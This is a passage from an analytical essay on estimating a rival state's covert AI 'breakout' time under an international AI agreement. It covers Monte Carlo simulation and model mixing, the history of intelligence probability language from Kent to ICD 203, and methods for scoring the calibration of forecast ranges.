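The times range from 3.4 to 43.4 months. This range exaggerates the uncertainty because the table treats δ and u as unrelated, even though δ is part of u. A follower that borrows faster also has a higher u, which partly cancels the gain in speed.

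A cleaner approach is to put the ranges on δ and on G₀/a, the time the follower would need if it borrowed nothing. That time is 30 months in the middle of the table. With G₀/a fixed at 30, doubling δ from 13% to 26% cuts the catch-up time from 12.2 months to 8.4, compared with 6.1 in the table. Choosing inputs that can sensibly vary independently removes a good part of the spread here.

The formula also assumes that the follower's research speed stays constant. In Gan's full model, research gets faster as AI improves, and matching the same lag and catch-up time then requires a δ of 10.6%.

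### Running the simulation

An analyst with a probability distribution for each input can combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one random value for each input from its distribution and calculates the resulting breakout time. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and sorts the results. The 500th shortest time is the 5th percentile, and the 5,000th is the median.

To illustrate with Gan's formula, suppose δ and G₀/a are both lognormal. Suppose also that δ has a median of 13% and a 90% range of 6.5% to 26%, while G₀/a has a median of 30 months and a 90% range of 10 to 90 months, a factor of three either way. Combining the AI Futures Project's range for hidden computing power, converted by the square-root rule, with a factor of two for uncertainty about the quality of the rival's research methods would give G₀/a about that much spread. The catch-up time then has a median of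 about 12 months and a 90% range of roughly 6 to 22 months.

Setting both inputs to their pessimistic ends would have given 4.9 months, at about the 2nd percentile. The gap between 4.9 and 6 months is the stacking error again, which is smaller here because there are only two inputs.

The computer should not always draw the inputs independently. A rival with a good intelligence service might be better at both hiding chips and learning what foreign laboratories have discovered. If computing power and borrowing always rose and fell together, 4.9 months would be the true 5th percentile.

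Epoch AI ran into a related problem with its smuggling estimate. It split 2025 into three periods, because a temporary ban on one type of chip had changed the market, and added the periods up. If it had drawn each period independently, high draws in one would often have cancelled low draws in another. For example, the total of three equal quantities, each uncertain by 60%, is uncertain by only 35% if their errors are independent, but by 60% if the errors move together. Dividing the year into periods adds no information about smuggling, so it should not make the total more certain. Epoch AI therefore added a random shock common to all three periods and adjusted its size until the spread for 2025 matched the spread for 2024.

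The same method works for breakout time. The analyst adds a hidden quantity, such as the government's ability to run secret projects, draws its value first in each run, and lets several inputs depend on it. Choosing how strongly they depend on it is another judgement, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that they don't depend on it at all.

### When the models themselves disagree

Simulation can account for uncertainty about the numbers in a model, but not about whether the model is right. For secret AI projects, the second kind of uncertainty is larger.

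Gan's formula and the AI Futures Project's reasoning give very different answers for a small project. Suppose a covert laboratory has a hundredth of the follower's normal computing power. By Gan's square-root rule, its own research runs at a tenth of the normal speed, so G₀/a rises from 30 months to 300. But T rises only from 12 months to 28, because in the formula the laboratory still borrows ideas as fast as before. The AI Futures Project treats computing power as a key driver of progress and expects a covert project to be very slow. In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader worked out that the cheating project would match top human experts only in about 2043 and reach superintelligence a year later, more than a decade after the deal began.

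Part of this difference comes from the end points, since Gan's follower only has to reach a frozen frontier. The rest comes from disagreement over whether a laboratory with few chips can use what it learns from others. Gan's assumption looks too generous for very small projects, because researchers need computing power to test and apply a borrowed idea.

Other people doubt that computing power will remain the bottleneck. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that researchers would probably find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* thought that sudden leaps at low computing power had a low base rate, but would worry more if somebody showed that much more effort would go into finding such leaps under the deal.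 There is some reason to expect this, because the scenario has enormous numbers of expert-level AI systems doing research by the mid-2030s. A base rate from the years when people did the research may therefore be too low. The AI Futures Project answers that the deal would deliberately hold back research on algorithms.

An analyst can represent this dispute with two models and a weight for each. In an invented example, the compute-bound model has a median breakout time of 120 months and a 90% range of 60 to 240. The leap model has a median of 6 months and a range of 3 to 12. The analyst thinks the compute-bound model is 90% likely to be right.

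To mix the models, the computer first picks one of them at random, with odds of nine to one, and then draws a breakout time from the model it picked. To average them, it draws a time from both models in every run and takes nine-tenths of one plus a tenth of the other. The results are not remotely alike:

| | 5th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-bound model alone | 60 months | 120 months |
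| Average of the two models | about 55 months | about 110 months |
| Mixture of the two models | 6 months | 113 months |

Averaging hides the danger because every run then includes a tenth of a leap, a scenario nobody believes in, and no run includes a full one. In the mixture, each run either has a leap or doesn't. A tenth of the runs are leaps, and half of those take less than six months, so the 5th percentile is six months.

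The low end of the distribution is very sensitive to the leap model's weight. Lowering that weight from 10% to 2% raises the 5th percentile from 6 months back to about 55, but raises the median only from 113 months to 119. Two analysts with almost the same median can therefore differ by years on the 5th percentile, which is the number a cautious planner cares about, so they should state the weight next to the result.

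Averaging is appropriate when two measurements of the same quantity have unrelated errors, because the errors partly cancel and the combined estimate should have a narrower range. Epoch AI averaged its diversion and resale draws in this way, with more weight on diversion, and notes that this narrowed the range and raised the median. An equal mixture of the two would have a range of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million H100e, compared with the published 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both are estimates of the same stock of chips, so some narrowing is justified, though probably not all of it, because both draw on press reports. Averaging doesn't suit rival theories of how AI progress works, because if one implies six months and another implies ten years, the truth is unlikely to lie in between.

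### Probability beyond the agreement's life

The mixture also produces many runs in which the rival does not break out while the agreement lasts. If the agreement lasts five years and the rival starts cheating on the first day, the leap model produces a breakout in nearly all of its runs, but the compute-bound model does so in only 5%. The cumulative curve therefore reaches 14.5% by the end of the agreement, and the remaining 85.5% is assigned to "not within the agreement's life".

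An analyst who asks experts only when, within the five years, the rival would succeed leaves out the chance that it would not succeed in that time. The 14.5% chance of success is then scaled up to 100%, which turns a 5% chance of breakout within six months into 34%. The planner would spend a great deal of money on a risk exaggerated by the wording of the question.

The opposite mistake is to treat a long breakout time as no threat. In *AI 2040*, the two governments pause in 2035 and resume in 2040, a few years before the covert project would have succeeded by the reader's calculation. The project doesn't succeed during the deal only because the deal ends on time. If the governments had extended the pause to 2045, some of the probability that fell after the deal's end would have fallen before it.

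The chance that a rival finishes its breakout before the agreement ends also depends on when it starts cheating. Under the illustrative distribution with a median of 18 months, a rival that cheats from the first day of a five-year agreement has about a 4% chance of running out of time. If it waits three years, it has 24 months left and a 33% chance of running out, assuming that waiting does not itself make the breakout faster.

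Some projects would never succeed, however long they had. Suppose the analyst puts the chance of such a failure at 20% and keeps the same distribution for the projects that succeed. The median then rises from 18 months to about 22, and the 5th percentile from 6 to 6.5. The average breakout time becomes undefined, because some runs have no breakout time. Percentiles are still usable, which is a practical reason to report them.

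### An illustrative rival

The illustrative distribution with a median of 18 months could come from a simulation of this kind. These inputs, also invented, would produce it:

| Input | Factor by which it could shorten or lengthen breakout (90% range) | Share of the total variance, on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden computing power | 1.93 | 36% |
| Quality of research methods | 1.78 | 28% |
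| Ideas borrowed from legal laboratories | 1.64 | 20% |
| Help from AI in the research | 1.56 | 16% |

The inputs are independent and lognormal, so their variances add on the log scale, and the total spread is 0.668. An analyst can use the last column to decide what to investigate. Hidden computing power contributes the most to the spread, but learning its exact value would narrow the distribution only modestly. If it equaled its median, the 90% range would shrink from 6–54 months to about 7.5–43 months.

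Independence is a convenience here. If each pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.3, the 5th percentile would fall from 6 months to 4. With independent inputs the simulation gives:

| Percentile | Breakout time in months |
|---|---|
| 1st | 3.8 |
| 5th | 6 |
| 10th | 7.6 |
| 25th | 11.5 |
| 50th (median) | 18 |
| 75th | 28 |
| 95th | 54 |

This example assumes that the rival will succeed given enough time, and it doesn't include a leap model. Adding one with a weight of 10%, as in the earlier example, would lower the 5th percentile from 6 months to about 5. That change is much smaller than in the compute-bound case because this distribution already allows for fast breakouts.

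## Putting the estimate into words: the language of intelligence analysis

An official who has to act on a breakout distribution will usually read it as a sentence or two in an intelligence report. American analysts have argued about how to write such sentences since the early 1950s. The argument began with an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

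In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates, which drafted joint assessments for the American government, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who had helped write the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His answer jolted the official, who, like his staff, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

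Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what probability they had in mind. Their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. This was the office's 29th estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had spent five months approving sentences that its members understood differently.

He and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give the terms fixed meanings. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and settled on five. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50%, "probably not" meant 30%, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%. They reserved "possible" for important matters whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned putting adjectives in front of it.

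Some colleagues laughed at the scheme and others fought it. Kent called his opponents the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded one point to the poets, that many readers are poets too and will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word. He gave up trying to print his chart in the back of every estimate.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey published alongside Kent's essay, David Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions. They agreed more closely on some expressions than on others. Analysts most often gave "probably" 75%, and nine in ten of them came within ten points of that. Only about half of each group agreed that closely on "serious possibility". The policy officers also tended to give lower figures than the analysts did, so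 they could take even a fairly clear word to mean a lower probability than an analyst intended.

### The official scales

Kent's idea eventually became official policy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets standards for the American intelligence agencies, prescribes seven probability bands, each with its own term, in its directive ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who state a likelihood in words must use these terms or a set of synonyms, such as "probable" for "likely".

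Allied governments have set the boundaries between terms at different probabilities. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) presents the American scale alongside the one Britain's Defence Intelligence used at the time, which Britain has since revised. NATO doctrine has used a simpler scale of five bands.

| United States (ICD 203) | British Defence Intelligence (2015) | NATO |
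|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote: under 10% | Highly unlikely: under 10% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Unlikely: 15–20% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Realistic possibility: 25–50% | |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 55–70% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 75–85% | |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: over 90% | Highly likely: over 90% |

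The British scale had no word for some probabilities, such as 12% or 72%. It also included "realistic possibility", the kind of phrase Kent had wanted to ban. The differences between the British and American scales would matter to states enforcing a treaty together, because an American analyst who wrote "unlikely" might mean 40%, while a British reader using the 2015 scale would take it to mean 20% at most.

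### Why a duration is harder to word

A single probability would have been enough for the Yugoslav estimate, which concerned an attack in 1951, but it can't describe a breakout time, which is a duration. If an analyst writes that breakout would take "about a year", that could mean the median, a minimum (as when people described the Iran deal's breakout time as "at least" a year), or a deadline by which the rival would almost certainly have finished.

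The three readings lead to very different distributions. Here each has the same spread as the illustrative distribution with a median of 18 months, and "minimum" and "deadline" stand for the 5th and 95th percentiles:

| What "about a year" means | Median | 90% range | Chance of breakout in under 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12 months | 4 to 36 months | 15% |
| Minimum | 36 months | 12 to 108 months | 0.4% |
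| Deadline | 4 months | 1.3 to 12 months | 73% |

As Ho and colleagues point out, people can read a bare number as "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly", so writing "12 months" instead of "about a year" doesn't remove the ambiguity. Readers also disagree about what vaguer phrases mean. Two-thirds of Wark's respondents took "next year or so" to mean one to two years, and the rest took it to mean one to three. They split more evenly over "next few years", which they read as two to three, two to four or two to five years. Hardly any of them said these phrases were impossible to define, so readers may feel sure of a meaning that the writer did not intend.

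"Could" is also ambiguous. Kent noted that analysts used it both for a possibility and for a capability, as in "the Soviets could develop" a certain radar. If a report warns that a rival "could break out within a year", a reader who takes this as a capability learns that the rival has the means to do so, but not how likely it is to succeed. A reader who takes it as a probability may assume even odds, since 50% was the most common answer in Wark's survey, although the probability in the illustrative distribution is 27%.

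An analyst can avoid most of this by turning the duration into a series of events with dates: breakout within 12 months, within 24 months and so on. Each has its own probability and therefore its own word. The illustrative distribution then reads as follows on the three scales:

| Breakout within | Probability | United States | Britain (2015) | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 27% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Unlikely |
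| 18 months | 50% | Roughly even chance | Realistic possibility | Even chance |
| 24 months | 67% | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 36 months | 85% | Very likely | Very likely | Likely |

Each of these statements also needs the condition "if the rival began cheating today", because readers can easily mistake "breakout within 12 months is unlikely" for a judgement that the rival will keep its promises.

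### What the bands lose

On the American scale, 21% and 44% are both "unlikely". In the illustrative distribution, the chance of breakout reaches 21% after about ten and a half months and 44% after about 16 months. Suppose one monitoring plan needs ten and a half months to detect and respond to a violation, while a cheaper plan needs 16. An analyst who follows ICD 203 would have to say that breakout is "unlikely" to happen before the response is complete under either plan, although the cheaper plan is twice as likely to fail.

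The lowest bands are narrower, but the ratio between their upper and lower limits is larger. "Very unlikely" runs from 5% to 20%, a fourfold difference. The 5% chance of breakout in under six months falls on the line between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely", so two analysts who agree on the number could choose different words for it.

Probability words can also imply advice. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. "Unlikely", for example, suggests that a planner needn't worry. Kent had been uneasy about this effect. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader told it is "improbable" will probably take a more negative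 view than the writer intended.

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report gave the plan "a fair chance". The report's author meant "not too good", but President John F. Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the episode to introduce a study of how much accuracy such vague wording loses.

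### Experiments on words and numbers

Publishing a scale does little to change how people read the words. Ho and colleagues analysed how British and Australian participants interpreted sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The panel defines "very likely" as more than 90% and "unlikely" as less than 33%. Although participants could consult these definitions, only about a quarter of their best guesses fell within the official ranges.

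Professional analysts did better. When the same team asked 27 British intelligence analysts what common terms meant to them, on average 53% of their answers matched the American scale and 56% matched the British one. The researchers also built a new scale from how 34 Canadian analysts used the words, and 79% of the British answers matched it. Wider bands are easier to match, which may explain part of the improvement.

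The results for small probabilities should worry anyone who plans around a low percentile. "Remote chance" means 1% to 5% on the American scale, but on average the British analysts thought 17% fitted it best, and the Canadians chose 23%. The groups were small and individual answers varied widely. Still, an official who reads of a "remote chance" of breakout within six months may imagine a risk several times greater than the analyst meant.

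Printing numbers beside the words helps readers interpret them. In experiments with climate sentences, repeated in 24 countries and 17 languages, people agreed more closely when each term's range was in the sentence than when it was in a separate table. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of presenting the ICD 203 terms and their numbers to 924 people online, and putting the numbers beside the terms again worked better.

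Friedman and colleagues instead tested whether analysts who think in percentages lose accuracy when they convert them into words. They used 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which 1,832 volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a given date. The researchers rounded every forecast to the middle of its verbal band, so that 70% became 67.5%, the midpoint of "likely". They measured how much this raised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. They repeated this with coarser scales, including one with three bands (like low, moderate and high confidence) and one with two (as when analysts write only "we judge" that something is so).

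| Scale used for rounding | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, top 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven ICD 203 bands | 0.7% | 6% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands | 31.4% | 562% |

Rounding to the seven American bands made most forecasters only slightly less accurate. The loss was larger for the best forecasters, who had made finer distinctions that turned out to be right, and it was concentrated at the extremes. When the researchers rounded to seven equal bands, the top forecasters' error rose by 86% on events they had considered less than 15% likely, but by only 2% on events near even odds. The probabilities at the dangerous end of a breakout distribution are similarly small.

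These figures probably understate in one respect how much accuracy is lost by using words, because the calculation assumes that every reader takes each term at its midpoint, which Kent's colleagues did not. On the other hand, the forecasts looked only 76 days ahead on average. An analyst judging a secret AI project over several years, with no past cases to learn from, may be unable to estimate probabilities as finely, and so may lose less by putting them into words.

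### The charge of false precision

The main objection to numbers is that they look more scientific than they are. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction. In 2007 America's National Intelligence Council defended its use of words by saying that precise numbers would imply "more rigor than we intend".

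If this is right, officials who see numbers should be more willing to take risks and less interested in further evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them American military officers, and about 3,000 members of the public. One experiment described proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue. Some participants read about the success factors in words, such as "likely", and others in numbers, such as "65 percent".

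The numbers made people more cautious. Among 199 officials who considered the rescue, average support for going ahead on a seven-point scale fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, and support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The effect on support was much weaker among the other officials, too small to distinguish from chance across three scenarios. Part of the caution may come from translating words into numbers, since an official who reads "likely" as 80% will find 65% discouraging.

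Caution carries a different risk under an AI treaty than in the hostage scenario, which presents waiting as prudent. A government that waits for better evidence after a violation takes longer to detect it, and the rival keeps working in the meantime.

A second experiment gave the objection more support. The researchers asked people to judge the probabilities of 35 statements about world affairs, using either percentages or the seven verbal terms. Those who used percentages were more overconfident, especially if they were already poor judges. Using numbers therefore led some writers to claim too much certainty, though it did not make readers reckless. Training may help. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved the judgements of national security officials. Checking whether a particular analyst's probabilities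 are accurate still requires a record of past estimates.

American intelligence agencies have also tried using numbers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in some of its reports in January 1976, after senior Pentagon officials complained about vague language. Of 750 readers surveyed, 128 replied, and most of those favoured the percentages. Some of the analysts involved worried that percentages would make hunches look more precise than they were. The practice faded within a few years, probably in large part because the officials who had pushed for it left.

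Analysts can answer part of the objection by rounding. Nobody can justify choosing 27% over 25% for a secret project, so they can report "about 25%". Small probabilities need more care, because rounding 2% up to 5% more than doubles the stated risk.

### Likelihood and confidence

The 1976 reports also graded the analyst's confidence in the sources A, B or C. Readers showed little enthusiasm for the letters, and the agency dropped them. But a probability alone does not show how good the evidence behind it is. Two analysts might both estimate 27%, one from inspectors' counts of the rival's chips and the other from only a few press reports.

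ODNI requires analysts to treat likelihood and confidence separately. Likelihood is the chance that something happens. Confidence describes the basis for that judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. For example, anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

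Despite the rule, the agencies still disagreed about what confidence levels meant, according to a paper from the National Intelligence University. ODNI released the paper in 2024, but its information dates from 2019. All the agencies looked mainly at sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, likewise observe that analysts and decision makers struggle to define "confidence".

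The university's authors trace part of the trouble to an overlap between probability and confidence, since weak evidence should affect both. In their invented example, an analyst could sensibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because such poor evidence cannot justify near certainty. They say the agencies could tighten the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or leave things alone, but they do not choose among these options.

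The overlap is easier to handle with a breakout distribution, because the width of the range already reflects much of what analysts mean by confidence. Giving a range of 17 to 19 months with low confidence would be as odd as the second Sylvania forecast. A planner who sees "low confidence" beside a range that is already suitably wide should not widen it again, since that would count the same uncertainty twice.

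A separate statement of confidence is still useful to show how far the estimate might move when new evidence arrives. In the earlier mixture of a compute-bound model and a leap model, a small change in the leap model's weight moved the 5th percentile by years but barely changed the median. An analyst unsure of that weight could reasonably have moderate confidence in the median but low confidence in the 5th percentile, a difference that a single confidence label for the whole estimate would hide.

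### A model statement

Caveats tend to get lost when people copy numbers out of reports. Kent describes how his office printed a red warning over tables of speculative figures on nuclear stockpiles, in case somebody separated the tables from the text. In a breakout estimate, the essential conditions are safest in the same sentence as the number.

The following statement for the invented rival uses the American terms with rounded percentages beside them, and keeps confidence in a paragraph of its own:

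> If Country X began hiding AI chips today, we estimate that it would need about 18 months from the first hidden chip to build AI systems that can carry out AI research without human help. This is our median, so a shorter time is as likely as a longer one. Our 90% range is 6 to 54 months, with a 5% chance of a shorter time and a 5% chance of a longer one. Country X would be unlikely (about 25%) to finish within 12 months, likely (about 65%) to finish within 24 and very likely (about 85%) to finish within 36. We make no judgement about whether Country X intends to cheat. We have moderate confidence in the median and low confidence in the 6-month figure. Nobody has observed a secret project of this kind, and we have assumed that Country X finds no sudden shortcut that needs few chips. If we gave such a shortcut a 10% chance, the 6-month figure would fall to about 5 months. Our largest source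 of uncertainty is the number of chips Country X could hide. Even if we knew that number exactly, our 90% range would still be about 7.5 to 43 months.

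## Testing whether a range can be trusted

The model statement gives Country X a 90% range of 6 to 54 months. An official cannot tell from clear wording alone whether to believe it. The analysts' 90% ranges may contain the truth nine times in ten, or only five. Statisticians check this by comparing a forecaster's past ranges with what happened.

### Calibration and sharpness

Analysts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often they are right, so about 90 of every 100 of their 90% ranges should contain the true value. Calibration alone does not make a range useful. A range of one month to fifty years will almost always contain a rival's breakout time, but it is too wide to help planners. An analyst can even score exactly 90% without knowing anything. *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated* describes how to do this by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and a tenth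 so absurd that it is sure to miss the true value.

The fifty-year range lacks sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines sharpness as how concentrated a forecast is, and recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. In one of the paper's simulations, a forecaster who issued the same broad distribution every day passed the standard calibration check as well as one who used the latest observations and gave narrower distributions. An official can see how sharp a range is as soon as it arrives, but needs outcomes to judge its calibration.

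### A score for ranges

The interval score measures both qualities at once. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain it for forecasts of disease. For a 90% range of breakout times, the score in months is

width of the range + 20 × (months by which the truth falls outside it),

and lower scores are better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance that the truth lies outside the range. This multiplier makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose an analyst raises the lower end of a range by one month. That always takes one month off the width, but it adds 20 to the score whenever the truth lies below the range. The gain and the expected loss balance when the chance of such a miss is 1 in 20, so the analyst does best by putting the lower end at the 5th percentile.

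Here are the scores of three invented ranges. The last column gives each range's average score over many cases if the illustrative distribution with a median of 18 months is correct.

| Stated 90% range | Breakout takes 10 months | Breakout takes 18 months | Breakout takes 40 months | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 54 months | 48 | 48 | 48 | 69 |
| 15 to 21 months | 106 | 6 | 386 | 175 |
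| 1 to 600 months | 599 | 599 | 599 | 599 |

If breakout happens to take 18 months, the narrow range easily gets the best score, so a single outcome can favor the worse analyst. Over many cases, the wide, honest range scores far better. The fifty-year range has the worst average score, even though it almost always contains the outcome.

Because the score counts misses in months, breakouts that take more than 21 months account for about three-quarters of the narrow range's average penalty, although planners worry more about the short ones. Anyone who reviews breakout estimates should separate the penalties for misses above and below the range, as Bracher and colleagues suggest, because this can reveal a bias in one direction.

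### How often 90% ranges contain the truth

Most people's ranges are much too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that in earlier studies, 90% ranges typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. In their own experiment, the researchers asked 92 students at a Californian university and 43 information technology professionals for 90% ranges on 40 questions, half about the university and half about the technology industry. They told the students to expect about four misses, but both groups' ranges contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

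Expertise made people's ranges only slightly more reliable. On questions with percentages as answers, their ranges contained the right answer 44% of the time in their own field and 41% of the time in the other group's. Experts centred their ranges closer to the truth but also made them narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Other students, asked to guess the results, expected the experts' ranges to contain the right answer 75% of the time. An official who consults a specialist on chips or covert programmes will probably get a better median, but may wrongly assume that the range is better too.

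People may give ranges that are too narrow partly because they want to be informative. In an example from McKenzie and colleagues, a house sells for $525,000. Many people would prefer an estimate of $480,000–$520,000 over one of $200,000–$800,000, although only the wider range contains the price. *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated* objects that most of these experiments never make clear how much a narrow range is worth, so narrow answers may not show that people misjudge their own knowledge. This is a fair point about psychology, but a range that is too narrow still harms a planner who relies on the 5th percentile, whatever the cause.

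### Officials and analysts

Friedman tested 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, most of whom were attending military colleges. They made 63,130 judgements of how likely statements were to be true, such as whether NATO's members outspend the rest of the world on defence. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything. Friedman's two-minute training, a text about earlier groups' overconfidence, improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274.

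The officials also tended to believe whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some of them whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others whether ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Across 280 such questions, the average probabilities for the two versions added up to 110% instead of 100%. Anyone asking one panel for the chance that a rival breaks out within 12 months should therefore ask another for the chance that it takes longer.

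By contrast, a Canadian study found that government analysts were well calibrated but underconfident. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and two outside experts later checked the outcomes. In 94% of cases, the probability was on the correct side of 50%. The probabilities were off by 12.7 percentage points on average, mainly because the analysts were too cautious, and they were more cautious on the harder and more important questions. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, also found good calibration and too little confidence.

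Friedman's officials answered a quick survey on many subjects, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew, had their drafts reviewed by managers, and had to defend their conclusions to sceptical readers. A breakout estimate would go through a process more like the Canadian one. But the Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, and the study left out conditional forecasts ("if X happens, Y is likely"), which include every breakout estimate.

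### Forecasting a rival's weapons

The closest historical parallel is the American effort to predict when the Soviet Union would have new weapons. Smith (1969), in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates*, reviewed the record as someone who had helped to write the estimates. His examples include:

| Soviet capability | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Medium jet bomber | 1950: in service in 1953 | 1954 |
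| Hydrogen bomb | March 1953: test possible by mid-1955 | Tested August 1953 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1954: ready for series production about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest | In service 1960 |
| Satellite | 1955: possible by 1958 | October 1957 |
| Missile defence | 1959: first capability between 1963 and 1966 | 1968 |

Smith concluded that when the analysts got a date wrong, they had usually underestimated how long the Soviets would need. His list is not a random sample, since he drew it up to answer a senator who had accused the agencies of complacency. It also includes errors in the more dangerous direction, where the Soviets finished sooner than forecast. The intercontinental missile arrived three years before the analysts' main forecast, in the year they had called the earliest possible. The one forecast here with a range, for missile defence, missed by two years on the late side.

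American forecasts of which countries would seek nuclear weapons began badly and then improved. Nicholas Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"* tabulates 199 judgements from 1957 to 1966. Only 6 of the 14 judgements expressed as certainties in 1957 and 1958 proved true, and most of the errors were false alarms. From 1960 to 1966, 29 of 31 proved true. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from the early failures. But over the whole period, three of the 36 possibilities judged to have no chance came true.

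Good Authority published a more favorable count, in which British and American estimates of the spread of nuclear technology were correct well over 90% of the time. Such rates depend on which judgements a researcher includes, and easy ones raise them. Smith objected to counting all of an agency's estimates for this reason, comparing it to calculating a major league team's batting average from games against amateurs.

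### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasts have a shorter record, with errors in both directions. The AI Futures Project compared the predictions in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, with what happened and found that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed ten months ahead would take about 15 months.

The group then made the opposite error. Kokotajlo wrote in April 2026 that AI coding had improved faster over the previous three to five months than he and his colleagues had expected. Their forecasts had therefore overestimated the time remaining, and a breakout estimate based on them would have led monitors to expect more time than they had.

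Neither comparison tests a range, because a scenario gives one date for each event and a median is a single value. The milestone Kokotajlo was forecasting, the full automation of coding, had not happened by April 2026, so nobody could yet compare the outcome with the probabilities. Two errors in opposite directions are a reason to use a wide range, but they do not show how wide it should be.

### Why breakout estimates resist scoring

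An analyst of AI treaties may never see an outcome to test an estimate against. If the agreement works, the rival never tries to break out, or other states stop it. A rival breaks out at most once, and one case cannot refute a small probability. Smith described the same problem with American estimates. In many of them, analysts predicted what would happen if Washington took some action, and Washington never took it. In others, they warned of events that the government may then have prevented by acting on the warning.

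A failed attempt provides some information. If inspectors close a secret project after 14 months, breakout would have taken longer than 14 months. That counts against an analyst who was sure it would take less than a year, but it doesn't show whether breakout would have taken 15 months or 15 years.

The rival may also plant evidence, and analysts may still disagree years later about whether it did. Around 1960, American estimates greatly exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles. In 1969 Senator Thomas Dodd called this "missile gap" a hoax engineered by Moscow. Smith replied that the agencies had had almost no hard information, false or otherwise, and had relied on American engineers' opinions of how fast missiles could be built. An office that blames a past error on deception will look for better ways to detect lies, while one that blames its own guesswork will widen its ranges.

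### Scoring the inputs

Some of the quantities in a breakout estimate later become known. An analyst can write down 90% ranges for the number of chips a country will declare, the date a data centre will open, or the month a Chinese model will match a given American one, and colleagues can score these ranges within a year or two.

Twenty such outcomes would reveal gross overconfidence. If an office's 5th percentiles were really 25th percentiles, there would be only a 0.3% chance that none of the 20 outcomes fell below them. Milder overconfidence could easily go unnoticed. If the 5th percentiles were really 10th percentiles, that chance would be 12%, compared with 36% for a calibrated office. These figures assume that the outcomes are independent. If the same shortage of electrical transformers delayed 20 data centres, they would provide far less evidence than 20 independent outcomes.

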